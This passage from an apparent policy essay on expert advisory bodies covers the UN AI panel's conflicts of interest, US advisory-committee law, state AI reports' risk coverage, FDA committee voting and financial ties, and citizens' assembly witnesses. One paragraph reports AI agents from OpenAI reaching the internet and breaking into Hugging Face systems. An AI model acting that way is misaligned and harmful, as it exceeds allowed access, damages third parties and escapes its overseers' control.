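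The panel's main gap is probably in its rules on who steps aside, more than in its declarations of interest. The preliminary report praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, describes Meta's Llama models as powerful, and lists Sberbank's GigaChat among the world's open models. Employees of all three companies sit on the panel. A panel with no company members might easily have mentioned all these well-known systems, but readers can't tell whether the employees drafted those passages, commented on them or left the discussion. Ukraine had already raised a possible conflict of interest involving Russia's nominee when the General Assembly voted, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*.

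Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems but then uses "developer-adjacent" evidence, such as the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling every few months. This example supports their objection less than it seems to, because the estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. A panel that refused evidence from anyone who works with AI companies would have little to say about the newest models. But this panel could still label each finding with who produced it, which would add a few words per claim.

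Their complaint about priorities is partly right. They say the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and covers existing harms much less thoroughly. Yet five of the report's eight headline findings concern unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, public information or human rights. The panel's next publication is stronger evidence for their complaint. In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as subjects for its first short briefs, but the first brief, published in September, was about losing control of AI.

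That brief examined an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Three of the same critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), complain in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model pursue the goals its developers intended, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can misbehave because a company gave it the opportunity. But they suggest different remedies, and a government that reads only about alignment is more likely to fund research than to look at liability law. The panel had said that it would address pressing issues as they arose, and a break-in by AI agents surely qualifies, but it hasn't explained how it chooses which issues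 to address. Oweke adds that these briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, which makes the choice matter more.

The panel doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the critics' proposals, but the UN had already answered them in part. It says that members serve in a personal capacity, that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and that the findings need no UN review or approval. This addresses the critics' question about whether states can filter the text, as they do at the IPCC, but not the secretariat itself. Oweke says that governments were unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, but the head of that office coordinates it anyway. As a partial safeguard, the three people who help to draft and edit the text answer to the panel on its content and to the United Nations University on everything else.

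In late September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after an investigation into the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Acknowledging conflicts is a start, but Tucker and colleagues were asking how they are handled. They want a standing committee with recusal rules, and pooled funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular output.

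The critics also have interests, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the publication that carried both critiques has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors. If anything, those ties give the critics reasons to go easy on the panel, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible. Readers could judge the panel's members in the same way if the UN published the disclosure forms it already collects.

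### Fair balance in American law

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that federal officials set up or use to get collective advice from outsiders. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee will perform. It also requires safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. Committees must generally announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes.

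Balance here means that a committee's members hold a fair range of opinions for the job it has been given. A committee on how to package computer chips might be fairly balanced with only engineers on it, but a committee on whether AI threatens the power grid would not be if all its members sold AI. The president's science council advises on science and technology policy as a whole, a job so broad that a membership of mostly technology executives is hard to call balanced.

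Challenges under the Act sometimes succeed. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ordered a national commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, to stop work until it complied with the Act. In the most relevant recent case, from 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate assessments to write a report on greenhouse gases. They worked in private. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and the Energy Department disbanded the group a few weeks later. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had violated the Act.

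The ruling was a clear win, but by then the report had been public for six months, and the Environmental Protection Agency had cited it in proposing to repeal the legal basis for its climate rules. A court can rule that a panel broke the law without undoing the use others have already made of its report. Judges also disagree about whether they can enforce the balance rule. In 2008 a federal appeals court declined to apply it to trade advisory committees that had no public health representative, because it found no meaningful standard for deciding what counts as fair balance. The requirements to meet openly and publish records are much easier to enforce, and they might do more good. If the five researchers had met in public, other climate scientists could have objected while the report was still a draft.

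### Which risks reach the report

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what official AI panels cover. They found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They listed every risk that the 18 reports mentioned, however briefly, and compared the list with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents in the research literature. The table gives the share of the reports and the share of the documents that mention each risk.

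| Risk | Research documents | State committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
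| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |

Committees thus paid about as much attention as researchers to jobs and misinformation, and more to systems that work badly for some groups of people. Half the reports mentioned surveillance and deliberate disinformation, about the same share as in the research, but few mentioned cyberattacks or weapons, and none mentioned AI acting against human goals. The engineer's warning about the grid belongs in the second row, which only three of the 18 reports mention at all. (The paper's text puts that figure at 13%, but its table has 16%, and three in 18 is the only count that fits.)

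With so few reports, some of these gaps could be due to chance. Migineishvili and colleagues marked five categories as significantly different, but their threshold was loose enough that chance alone might produce several. Chance is much less likely to explain why no committee mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. If committees had mentioned it at the same rate as the researchers, the odds of all 18 leaving it out would be below one in 100,000.

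A fairer objection is that the comparison is biased against the state reports. The catalogue draws on documents written to classify AI risks, which mention many of them, while a state task force on schools and hiring had no such aim. States also can't do much about weapons. Most of the reports date from 2023 to early 2025, when there was less evidence of models acting on their own, and a committee writing today would probably say more. But the power grid is partly a state responsibility, and committees did discuss benefits well outside their main subjects. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report discussed nine sectors and found that benefits got more attention than risks. No report mentioned a risk for agriculture.

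They suspect the committees' sources are partly to blame, and evidence from New Jersey gives this some support. The state's report calls for attention to underserved communities, but of the 35 outsiders who informed the committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from government representatives and from staff of Microsoft and Google.

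Industry's presence might explain why the reports dwell on benefits, but it doesn't obviously explain why they don't mention losing control of AI. By 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the Senate about severe risks. Perhaps the companies sent different people to the states, whose job was to help agencies use AI. Or perhaps someone raised the subject and the committee, fairly or not, didn't find it credible. The reports don't show which happened. New Jersey recorded who its 35 contributors were, and if it had also published what each of them said, anyone could check which warnings the committee heard and left out.

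## Voting rules and financial ties in drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a full transcript about a month after each drug advisory committee meeting. The transcript is typically 300 to 500 pages long and includes every member's vote and the reasons for it. Researchers can compare what members said with how they voted, and later check whether the drug harmed anyone. One systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found 18 studies of financial ties on these committees alone. No AI panel has yet left a comparable record, so outsiders can't tell, for example, which warnings New Jersey's AI committee heard and then left out.

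### How a drug committee works

The FDA decides on many drugs without outside advice and calls a committee for hard cases, such as when trial results conflict. According to *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010), a committee usually has about eleven members who serve four-year terms, and the agency can add temporary specialists who know the disease. One member represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry but can't vote.

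Meetings normally last a day. The company, which supplies much of the evidence but has no vote, presents its analysis of the trial data, and FDA staff present theirs. Committee members question them both, and anyone who has registered can speak. The members then discuss between two and six questions that the FDA wrote beforehand, and vote yes or no on some of them, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

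According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, the FDA follows 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones. Part of that gap must exist because committees tend to be unanimous when the evidence is clear, but one dissenter probably also gives the agency a little more room to disagree. The FDA can also choose not to consult a committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the agency referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, and 6% in 2021. In 2021 it also approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite a committee's clear opposition.

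### The switch to simultaneous voting

Until 2007, committee members voted aloud in turn, each giving a name, a vote and the reasons before the next person spoke. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member the chairman called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Its manufacturer took Vioxx off the market in 2004, and the FDA drew heavy criticism for not acting sooner.

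Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously, at some early meetings by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons. Each member then states the vote for the record and explains it. The FDA's official reason for the change was that early votes might create momentum. Urfalino and Costa place the reform in a period when critics thought the committees were too friendly to drug companies and, because so many votes were unanimous, suspected that conformity helped the companies. Votes are still public, and Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a secret ballot.

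They also point out that the reform changed two things at once. Members used to give their vote and their reasons together, so someone could say "yes, as long as the label warns about heart disease", and the next voter might then be answering a slightly different question. Members now press a button before giving their reasons, which prevents this and makes the votes easier to add up, but a member who wants to qualify her answer has to wait until the chair has announced the tally.

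*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares meetings before and after the switch, using the transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and the 1,091 questions on which members voted. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the switch and about 26% after it. The drugs, questions and members also changed over those years. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimate that the switch lowered the chance of a unanimous vote from 44.5% to 32.1%, a drop of about 12 percentage points, compared with 19 before adjustment.

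In the discussions before the vote, members also shared the speaking time more equally, and the gap between the most and least assertive speakers narrowed. The proportion of questions addressed to a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. These shifts are modest, but they all suggest that members made more effort to learn what their colleagues thought.

The researchers attribute this to the members' incentives. Under the old rule, a cardiologist who was unsure about the statistics could keep quiet during the discussion and wait to hear how the statistician voted. Under the new rule, she has to ask him beforehand, because she won't otherwise learn his view before she votes. Members know the voting rule when the meeting starts, so it can affect the whole meeting.

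To test this explanation, the researchers measured how much ground each meeting's discussion covered. They used software that places each word at a point in an abstract space, with words of similar meaning close together, and measured how widely a meeting's words were spread. They then estimated how much the switch widened the spread and how much a wider spread reduced the chance of unanimity. By multiplying the two estimates, they attributed 52.5% of the switch's effect on unanimity to the change in discussion. The remaining effect, which would include members copying earlier votes, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that copying is an incomplete explanation and that better discussion was the larger benefit.

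This seems somewhat too strong. The remaining effect is so imprecise that the data are consistent both with no copying and with copying that accounts for the entire fall in unanimity. The spread of words is also an indirect measure. A committee that wandered off the subject would score well on it, because the software can't distinguish a new and relevant risk from a digression. Still, the more equal speaking time and the extra questions don't depend on that measure, and they are hard to explain if only the way members cast their votes changed.

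### Did the committees give better advice?

The researchers next followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted it as a mistake if the drug later left the market because it was unsafe or didn't work, or if the FDA added or strengthened a boxed warning, the most serious safety warning it puts on a label. The table, rearranged from their counts, shows what happened to all 215 drugs.

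| Outcome | Sequential voting (70 drugs) | Simultaneous voting (145 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 (9%) | 5 (3%) |
| Boxed warning from the start | 27 (39%) | 77 (53%) |
| Boxed warning added later | 14 (20%) | 6 (4%) |
| Boxed warning at either time | 41 (59%) | 83 (57%) |

Fewer drugs left the market after the switch, but only 11 did so in total. If the voting rule made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in the same direction about one time in ten.

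The fall in late warnings is much too large to be chance. Of the drugs that started without a boxed warning, 33% got one later under the old rule and 9% under the new one. The share of drugs that ever got a boxed warning hardly changed, but under the new rule the FDA put more of the warnings on the label at the start. The researchers take this as a sign that committees were describing the risks more accurately. That may be right, since a committee that discusses a drug more widely should notice more of its dangers. But the FDA decides what goes on the label, and it could have become quicker to warn for other reasons. In 2007 Congress gave the agency stronger powers over drug safety after approval, and it was under pressure over Vioxx.

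The committees recommended 67% of new drugs before the switch and 72% after it, a difference small enough to be chance, so they didn't avoid mistakes simply by rejecting more drugs. Nobody can count the good drugs they turned down, because those drugs rarely reach the market.

Every committee switched voting rules on the same day, so none kept the old rule as a comparison. Anything else that changed around August 2007 is a possible explanation. The most obvious alternative is a reform of the conflict rules, which made it harder for members with financial ties to get waivers to serve and limited how many the FDA could grant. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that when Congress in effect excluded these members, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often.

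Less expert members might have disagreed more because they were less sure of the evidence, but it is harder to see how they would have had broader discussions or recommended safer drugs. The results also held when the *Management Science* researchers limited their analysis to the three years on either side of the switch, compared meetings with the same chair, and looked separately at committees where at least three-quarters of the members had served under both rules. So it is fairly likely that the new rule reduced unanimity and improved discussion. The claim that it led to safer drugs is weaker, mainly because none of these checks rules out a change in how the FDA itself used warnings.

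### Herding and the order of speaking

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, defend a view closer to the FDA's original worry. They analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. In their model, each member forms a private impression of the drug, which is wrong about 20% of the time. Some members vote on that impression alone, while others also consider the votes they have just heard. They estimate how many members are of each type from the order of votes under the old rule, and use votes under the new rule to learn how members behave when they can't hear each other.

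About half the members (48%) were willing to learn from earlier votes, but Newham and Midjord estimate that about 9% of votes were herd votes, meaning that the member voted differently from how she would have voted without knowing the others' votes. The share is smaller because the earlier votes often agreed with what the member already thought. On a committee of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question.

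One vote can decide whether a committee is unanimous. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of a drug that is equally likely to be good or bad, committees are unanimous 9% of the time with simultaneous voting and 25% of the time with sequential voting. This gap is nearly as large as the one in real committees, which leaves little for discussion to explain, whereas the *Management Science* study attributes more than half of the real gap to discussion. Both studies simplify the question. Newham and Midjord's model contains no discussion, and the *Management Science* study doesn't measure copying directly but treats it as part of whatever discussion fails to explain. A convener can choose simultaneous voting before this disagreement is settled, because both explanations favour it.

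Following earlier voters helps when they are right and the member would otherwise have voted the wrong way. Newham and Midjord found that simultaneous voting still does better overall because of a few cases where the early votes were wrong and others followed. Its advantage is larger when members' private information is poor. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to pay attention to earlier votes (55% against 38%), and people at their first meeting sided with the majority more often. Patient representatives were among the hardest to sway.

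Simultaneous voting doesn't stop the people who speak first from influencing the discussion. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee studied non-unanimous votes by the FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who sat where they would speak later were significantly more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once.

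This can be compatible with the herding result, even though a member who copies earlier votes should end up in the majority, because Broniatowski and Magee left out unanimous votes. Any meeting where everybody followed the first few voters is therefore missing from their data. In the remaining meetings, early speakers may define the problem and win over undecided members, so a member who sees it differently speaks too late to persuade them. Alternatively, the chair, who helps to decide the seating, may put likely objectors at the far end. Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and members' backgrounds across the drug committees, which counts against this second explanation, but they didn't study this panel.

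The heart-device panel is a small sample, and the result for simultaneous votes is only just significant. It also shows that some FDA panels voted simultaneously before 2006. If the *Management Science* study counted any of those meetings as sequential, it underestimated the effect of the switch.

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled how FDA committees learned from question-and-answer sessions between 2007 and 2020. They estimate that halving or removing the time for discussion would generally make recommendations much less accurate. Their measure of accuracy depends on their model and on the reasons members gave for their votes, so it is less solid than a count of withdrawn drugs, but the result fits with other evidence that discussion helps. For a chair who wants to remove the influence of early speakers, it would be safer to keep the discussion and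 change who opens it, or to ask members to write down their first impressions before anyone speaks.

### Do members with financial ties vote differently?

In February 2005 a committee of 32 considered whether three related painkillers, including Vioxx, should be on the market. Ten members had financial ties to drug companies. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reports that members who had received consulting fees from the makers voted in favour of the drugs 93% of the time, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended removing two of the three drugs.

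That meeting is the most frightening example, but it isn't typical. Lurie and colleagues examined all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie at 73% of them, and the FDA very rarely made anyone step aside. They then recalculated votes on specific drugs without the members who had ties. This made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but it never changed which side won.

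Members with any financial tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one in the same meeting. Oddly, the pattern came from members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, who were 20% more likely to vote for it. Ties to the maker itself showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings had the mix of votes and ties needed for that comparison. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have already screened out the members closest to the maker, or that a tie to any drug company signals a generally friendly attitude to the industry.

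*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. It separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from those with ties to both the maker and its competitors. Members with ties only to the maker had 49% higher odds of voting for the drug than members with no ties. If a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting yes, this would raise it to about 69%. Members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had nearly five times the odds of members with no ties, which would raise the same 60% to about 88%. Members with ties to several companies voted much like members with none.

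Cooper and Golec found that, under the FDA's narrow definition of a financial tie, committee members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were significantly less likely to. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, used ties that members had disclosed in their scientific papers and ties reported to the government. They found that members with ties were more likely to vote for a drug and were also more skilled, and that removing the ties would have only a small effect on votes.

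| Study | Type of tie | Votes, compared with members without such ties |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | To the drug's maker | No clear difference |
| Lurie and colleagues | To a competitor | 20% more likely to favour the drug |
| Pham-Kanter | To the maker only | Odds of favouring it 49% higher |
| Pham-Kanter | To the maker and competitors | No clear difference |
| Cooper and Golec | FDA's narrow definition | Slightly more likely to approve |
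| Cooper and Golec | Broader definition | Less likely to approve |
| Kyle and Camara | Disclosed in papers or reported to government | More likely to approve, but a small effect |

The findings disagree less than they seem to. If 60% of members without ties vote yes, Pham-Kanter's 49% increase in the odds makes a member with an exclusive tie about 15% more likely to do so. Lurie and colleagues couldn't rule out an increase of that size for ties to the maker, and they may have had too few meetings to detect it.

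The studies' definitions of a financial conflict explain more of their disagreement. Someone who sits on one company's advisory board has a reason to please that company. A researcher who runs trials for six companies has less reason to please any one of them, and a measure that counts both people as conflicted will mostly average away the first person's bias. Broader definitions also pick out more busy, successful scientists, because companies want to work with them. If those scientists are quicker to spot a weak trial, they may vote against more drugs despite their ties. That would account for the change of sign in Cooper and Golec's results, but not for why Kyle and Camara, who also looked well beyond what members tell the FDA, found that ties were associated with more votes for approval.

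The researchers have interests too. Lurie and colleagues worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. The National Center for Health Research's *FDA Panels* points out that Golec had earlier worked on a report for an institute funded by the former head of the drug company G.D. Searle. That report found that members with and without waivers voted alike. Each team leans as one might expect, but each also published a result that doesn't suit its side. Lurie and colleagues reported that ties never reversed a vote, and Cooper and Golec reported a weak but consistent link between ties and approval.

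Owning shares in a drug company may be a smaller problem for a committee member than working as its adviser. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings barely moved the share prices of the companies they affected, which suggests that a member with some stock had little to gain from her vote. Advising a company can bring yearly fees, friendships and early access to data, none of which depend on the share price.

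### What exclusion costs

The argument over excluding experts with conflicts of interest would be much easier to settle if panels could replace each of them with an equally good independent expert, but the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Wood and Mador, whose analysis Medical Xpress (2013) described, found that the FDA had never reached the legal cap on waivers, and concluded that there were plenty of qualified scientists without industry ties. Lurie and colleagues noted that seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept the rate of conflicts at or below 20%. But filling the seats doesn't show that the new members were as good. Cooper and Golec's finding that average expertise dropped is more direct evidence on that question. Votes for approval also rose, which was the opposite of what supporters of exclusion had wanted.

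In the *Management Science* study, discussions were somewhat broader when committee members had larger declared conflicts of interest. This may be because the FDA tends to accept a member with a conflict only when that person knows something the others don't.

Rules on industry payments also tend to miss some committee members' ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the maker of the drug under review. Representatives often didn't mention the group at the meeting, and even when they did, the public couldn't easily find out who funded it. About 2% of the FDA's disclosure form covers such relationships, under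 the heading "Other Involvements". These ties could have influenced votes, but Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the representatives vote differently.

### The 2025 decision on company employees

In April 2025, then FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer serve as official committee members. But according to the FDA, the limit applies only "where statutorily allowed", so company employees can still be representative members when the law requires one. The agency can also make an exception in the rare case where only a company employee has the necessary expertise. Company employees can still attend and present their views like anyone else.

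The industry employees removed by the directive couldn't vote. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* quotes Kanter as saying that the harder problem is the industry ties of the scientific members, which the directive didn't address. She also said that a 1997 law is usually read as requiring an industry representative on every committee created since then. Without these representatives, committees probably lose some useful information about manufacturing and supply, which the representatives could volunteer but the company under review can generally give only when a member asks.

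Makary has since left, and the acting commissioner has reversed some of his policies, so the directive may not last. The rules on scientific members are still partly unfinished. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had not completed guidance on how it judges conflicts of interest, more than 13 years after a law required that guidance.

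Voting rules, such as a ban on company employees, can do little when committee members have already taken a side, as a vote in July 2026 shows. An FDA committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of good evidence that they are safe or work (Fidler 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The peptides are unapproved drugs that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favours. The panel included experts who promote peptides (Perrone 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and the agency's staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*).

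### What an AI panel can borrow

Simultaneous voting is the easiest practice to copy. It costs nothing, and both explanations of why it helps apply to AI. Members of AI panels are often serving for the first time and judging thin evidence. Newham and Midjord found that people were most likely to follow earlier votes, or that following them was most harmful, under these conditions. A panel that doesn't vote could still use the idea. The UN panel's forty members, for instance, could each record whether they accept a draft finding before the co-chairs give their views.

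Simultaneous voting may improve discussion less in private meetings. The *Management Science* researchers think it helps partly because FDA committee members speak in public and worry about looking foolish, so they need a reason to ask questions. That worry may be smaller behind closed doors, as at the Senate's AI Insight Forums. The rule may also do less on a permanent committee whose members trade favours over many decisions.

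The larger obstacle is that panel members may not have seen the same evidence. Before a drug committee meets, every member receives the same briefing documents, with the company's analysis and the FDA's, so members who disagree are disagreeing about the same trial. On a panel considering the substation test, an executive may have read the logs, an academic a summary, and a critic a newspaper article. An eight-to-five vote might then reflect only differences in what members had read. Before a vote meant much, the convener would need to obtain the logs and circulate them, and would need staff able to produce an independent analysis, as the FDA does.

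The question also has to be specific enough to vote on. "Is this drug safe and effective for adults with high blood pressure?" specifies the product, the use and the patients. A yes-or-no vote on "Does AI threaten the power grid?" would not be very informative, because that question doesn't specify a model, a use or a group of users. A better question would be whether a particular model gives people without security training a substantially better chance of getting into an undefended control network. Members could answer that from the test, and then vote separately on whether real substations resemble the replica.

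Pham-Kanter's results also suggest that a researcher who advises only one AI company deserves a closer look than one who has small contracts with five. This is an extrapolation, and the AI industry differs in ways that could make ties matter more. It has only a few leading developers, and an employee or adviser may own shares in one of them that are worth more than everything else she has. The finding that committee meetings barely affect share prices came from drug companies with many products, and a panel that could restrict an AI company's main product might affect its value much more. Disclosure forms should also ask who funds the organisations that witnesses work for or help to run, which drug regulators have largely overlooked.

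Drug committees can also learn from mistakes that show up later as withdrawals and new warnings, an advantage that an AI panel can't easily reproduce, though 17 years of meetings yielded only 11 withdrawals to learn from. If an AI panel wrongly declares a model harmless, an attack might reveal the error. But if it warns that amateurs can get into substations, and utilities respond by putting defenders on their networks, the attack may never happen, and people may later conclude that the panel exaggerated.

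## Expert witnesses in citizens' assemblies

Unlike members of a drug committee, who can read a clinical trial for themselves, members of a citizens' assembly usually can't check an expert's claim, so they are in the position of Goldman's novice. But they have some advantages over a senator. Most have no stake in the result and no voters to impress, they spend days on a single subject, and they can discuss each witness among themselves afterwards.

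Critics of assemblies worry about expert domination, in which members end up repeating what the experts told them, sometimes without openly deferring to them. An expert can also influence members by framing an issue so that some aspects seem central and others irrelevant. An engineer who presents the substation test as a question of national security will start a different discussion from one who presents it as a question of what utilities spend on network defense, even if both report the same three break-ins.

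### How witnesses are chosen and questioned

*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) ranks five ways of choosing witnesses by how much control assembly members have. The least desirable is for the body that commissioned the assembly to recommend them. Having an oversight panel do so is somewhat better, particularly if the panel's own members disagree about the issue. It is better still for assembly members to decide how to choose witnesses, pick them from a list of willing candidates, or name whomever they want to hear. However, members with full control may not know at the start what they need to learn, and may pick people who already agree with them.

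South Australia found a good compromise in 2016. Fifty jurors considering the state's role in the nuclear industry chose witnesses from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. A later jury of 350 chose from 200 candidates, 40 of whom the jurors had added. Under this system, critics can put themselves forward, and the convener can't quietly leave them out.

Organisers often lack the time and money to recruit a balanced group of witnesses. Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries, a small kind of assembly, which discussed wind farms in three Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014. An oversight board suggested witnesses, and the organisers approached 25 people to get seven, all of them men. One was a board member who took part because the organisers could find nobody else. In a Canadian project on electricity, organisers approached 34 people, also to get seven.

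None of the projects in the comparison paid witnesses for their time. Unpaid weekend work probably favours people whose employer or cause benefits from their attendance. For example, an AI company can send someone on salary, while an academic critic has to give up a Saturday.

Each of the Scottish juries heard five witnesses on its first day. One gave neutral background, two argued for wind farms and two argued against. They spoke for 10 to 15 minutes each, and the jurors had about 20 minutes for questions in each session. Witnesses answered any leftover questions by email before the second day, when the jurors deliberated without them. Two of the organisers stayed in the room to look things up in the evidence. This arrangement tests claims better than most hearings do, because jurors can still get answers to questions they think of after the witnesses have spoken.

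The organisers asked the neutral witness to explain the context "rather as a teacher might", and the others to present evidence and arguments for their own positions. In interviews, at least three of the seven said they saw their job as educating the jurors, and four doubted that the jurors could learn much. According to Roberts and colleagues, the jurors learned a great deal. They scrutinised the witnesses' claims and asked mostly factual questions.

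The disputes between the witnesses resembled those between AI executives and their critics. All the witnesses in favour of wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. One witness thought it unfair to put industry representatives alongside voluntary groups that couldn't match their slick presentations. Some of the non-academics called the academics "loose cannons" because nobody held them accountable for what they said. Every witness considered his own evidence sound and his opponents' poor. The organisers had asked for slides in advance but nobody sent any, and some witnesses made claims they couldn't support.

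Roberts and colleagues relied mainly on interviews with the witnesses, so we can't tell from their study whether jurors believed the industry side more. They found that jurors and other witnesses doubted that the neutral witness was neutral. One person complained that nobody was there to cross-examine him. An AI assembly would have this problem too, since almost anyone qualified to give the opening talk has worked with a lab, a safety nonprofit or a campaign. It might help to have two people with different views write the talk together, or to let both sides object to it beforehand.

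The witnesses all disliked the debate format, mostly because complex issues have more than two sides. But some evidence from other assemblies suggests that members feel freer to think for themselves once they learn that the experts disagree. Roberts and colleagues recommend a mixture, in which several witnesses, including some undecided ones, answer questions as a panel. They also suggest teaching members to assess evidence before any witness speaks, and broadcasting the testimony so that outside experts can correct it. Most of the Scottish witnesses said they probably wouldn't do it again, so a convener also has to make the work more rewarding.

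### The Finnish experiment

In March 2021, researchers in Finland tested whether the experts citizens hear first have a lasting advantage. There was reason to suspect that order matters, because members of American heart-device panels who spoke late in the discussion more often ended up in the minority. The citizens in Finland discussed the government's Covid-19 restrictions. The researchers sent postcards to 6,000 randomly chosen residents, and 70 people took part online for the whole weekend, about four hours each day.

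The researchers divided the participants into two groups of 35. On Saturday, one group questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while the other questioned an epidemiologist and the doctor in charge of one city's pandemic response. On Sunday, the groups swapped experts. The researchers expected the health experts to make people more supportive of strict rules, the legal and social experts to make them more critical, and whichever pair spoke first to have more influence.

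Members watched short videos about the experts' work instead of hearing lectures. Groups of six to eight then agreed on questions and ranked them by priority. The experts hadn't seen the questions and had about two minutes each to answer. Afterwards, the small groups discussed what they had heard. Members filled in surveys when they signed up, on Saturday and on Sunday.

One result looked like the expected pattern. After hearing the health experts on Saturday, members of that group agreed more strongly that the government should use clear restrictions and orders instead of recommendations, but the shift reversed after they heard the legal and social experts on Sunday. Agreement with two other statements, about basic rights and about putting the healthcare system first, did not change significantly.

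The researchers also combined members' support for five restrictions, such as closing schools, into an index from 0 to 50. Support rose slightly in both groups on both days. Each day it rose a little more in the group that had just heard the legal and social experts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The gaps between the groups were only 0.66 and 0.31 points, and chance could easily explain them. The researchers concluded that neither the experts' field nor the order of the hearings had a systematic effect on members' opinions.

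This is mildly reassuring for a convener who can't get an executive and a critic to come on the same day. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 35 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would be likely to detect only a gap of at least about eight points on the 50-point index. Surveying the same people three times makes the test more sensitive, though probably not enough to detect a shift of a point or two.

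The experts were also fairly moderate. The health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules, and the legal and social experts more about basic rights and inequality, but all of them thought Finland had done relatively well. Witnesses who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone are much further apart. About 64% of the members were highly educated, compared with 23% of Finns, and graduates may be more used to questioning experts. The members had also lived with the restrictions for a year, so many probably had settled opinions. An assembly on AI and the power grid would include many people who had never thought about the subject and might be easier to influence.

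Both groups heard both sides, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when one side never appears. Saturday's result suggests that the missing side matters, because the group that heard the health experts that day reported more support for strict orders that evening than it did a day later.

The experts' fields also affected what people talked about. Members directed most of their questions about the harm from restrictions to the legal and social experts, and asked only the health experts about vaccine coverage and new variants of the virus. This was partly because the researchers had told members to ask questions that suited each expert's specialism. An AI assembly that hears only from machine learning engineers may likewise never ask who defends electrical substations, even if nobody discourages the question.

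The researchers suspect that members resisted the experts' influence because they wrote the questions themselves and didn't sit through polished lectures. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't run a version with lectures for comparison.

### When influence becomes domination

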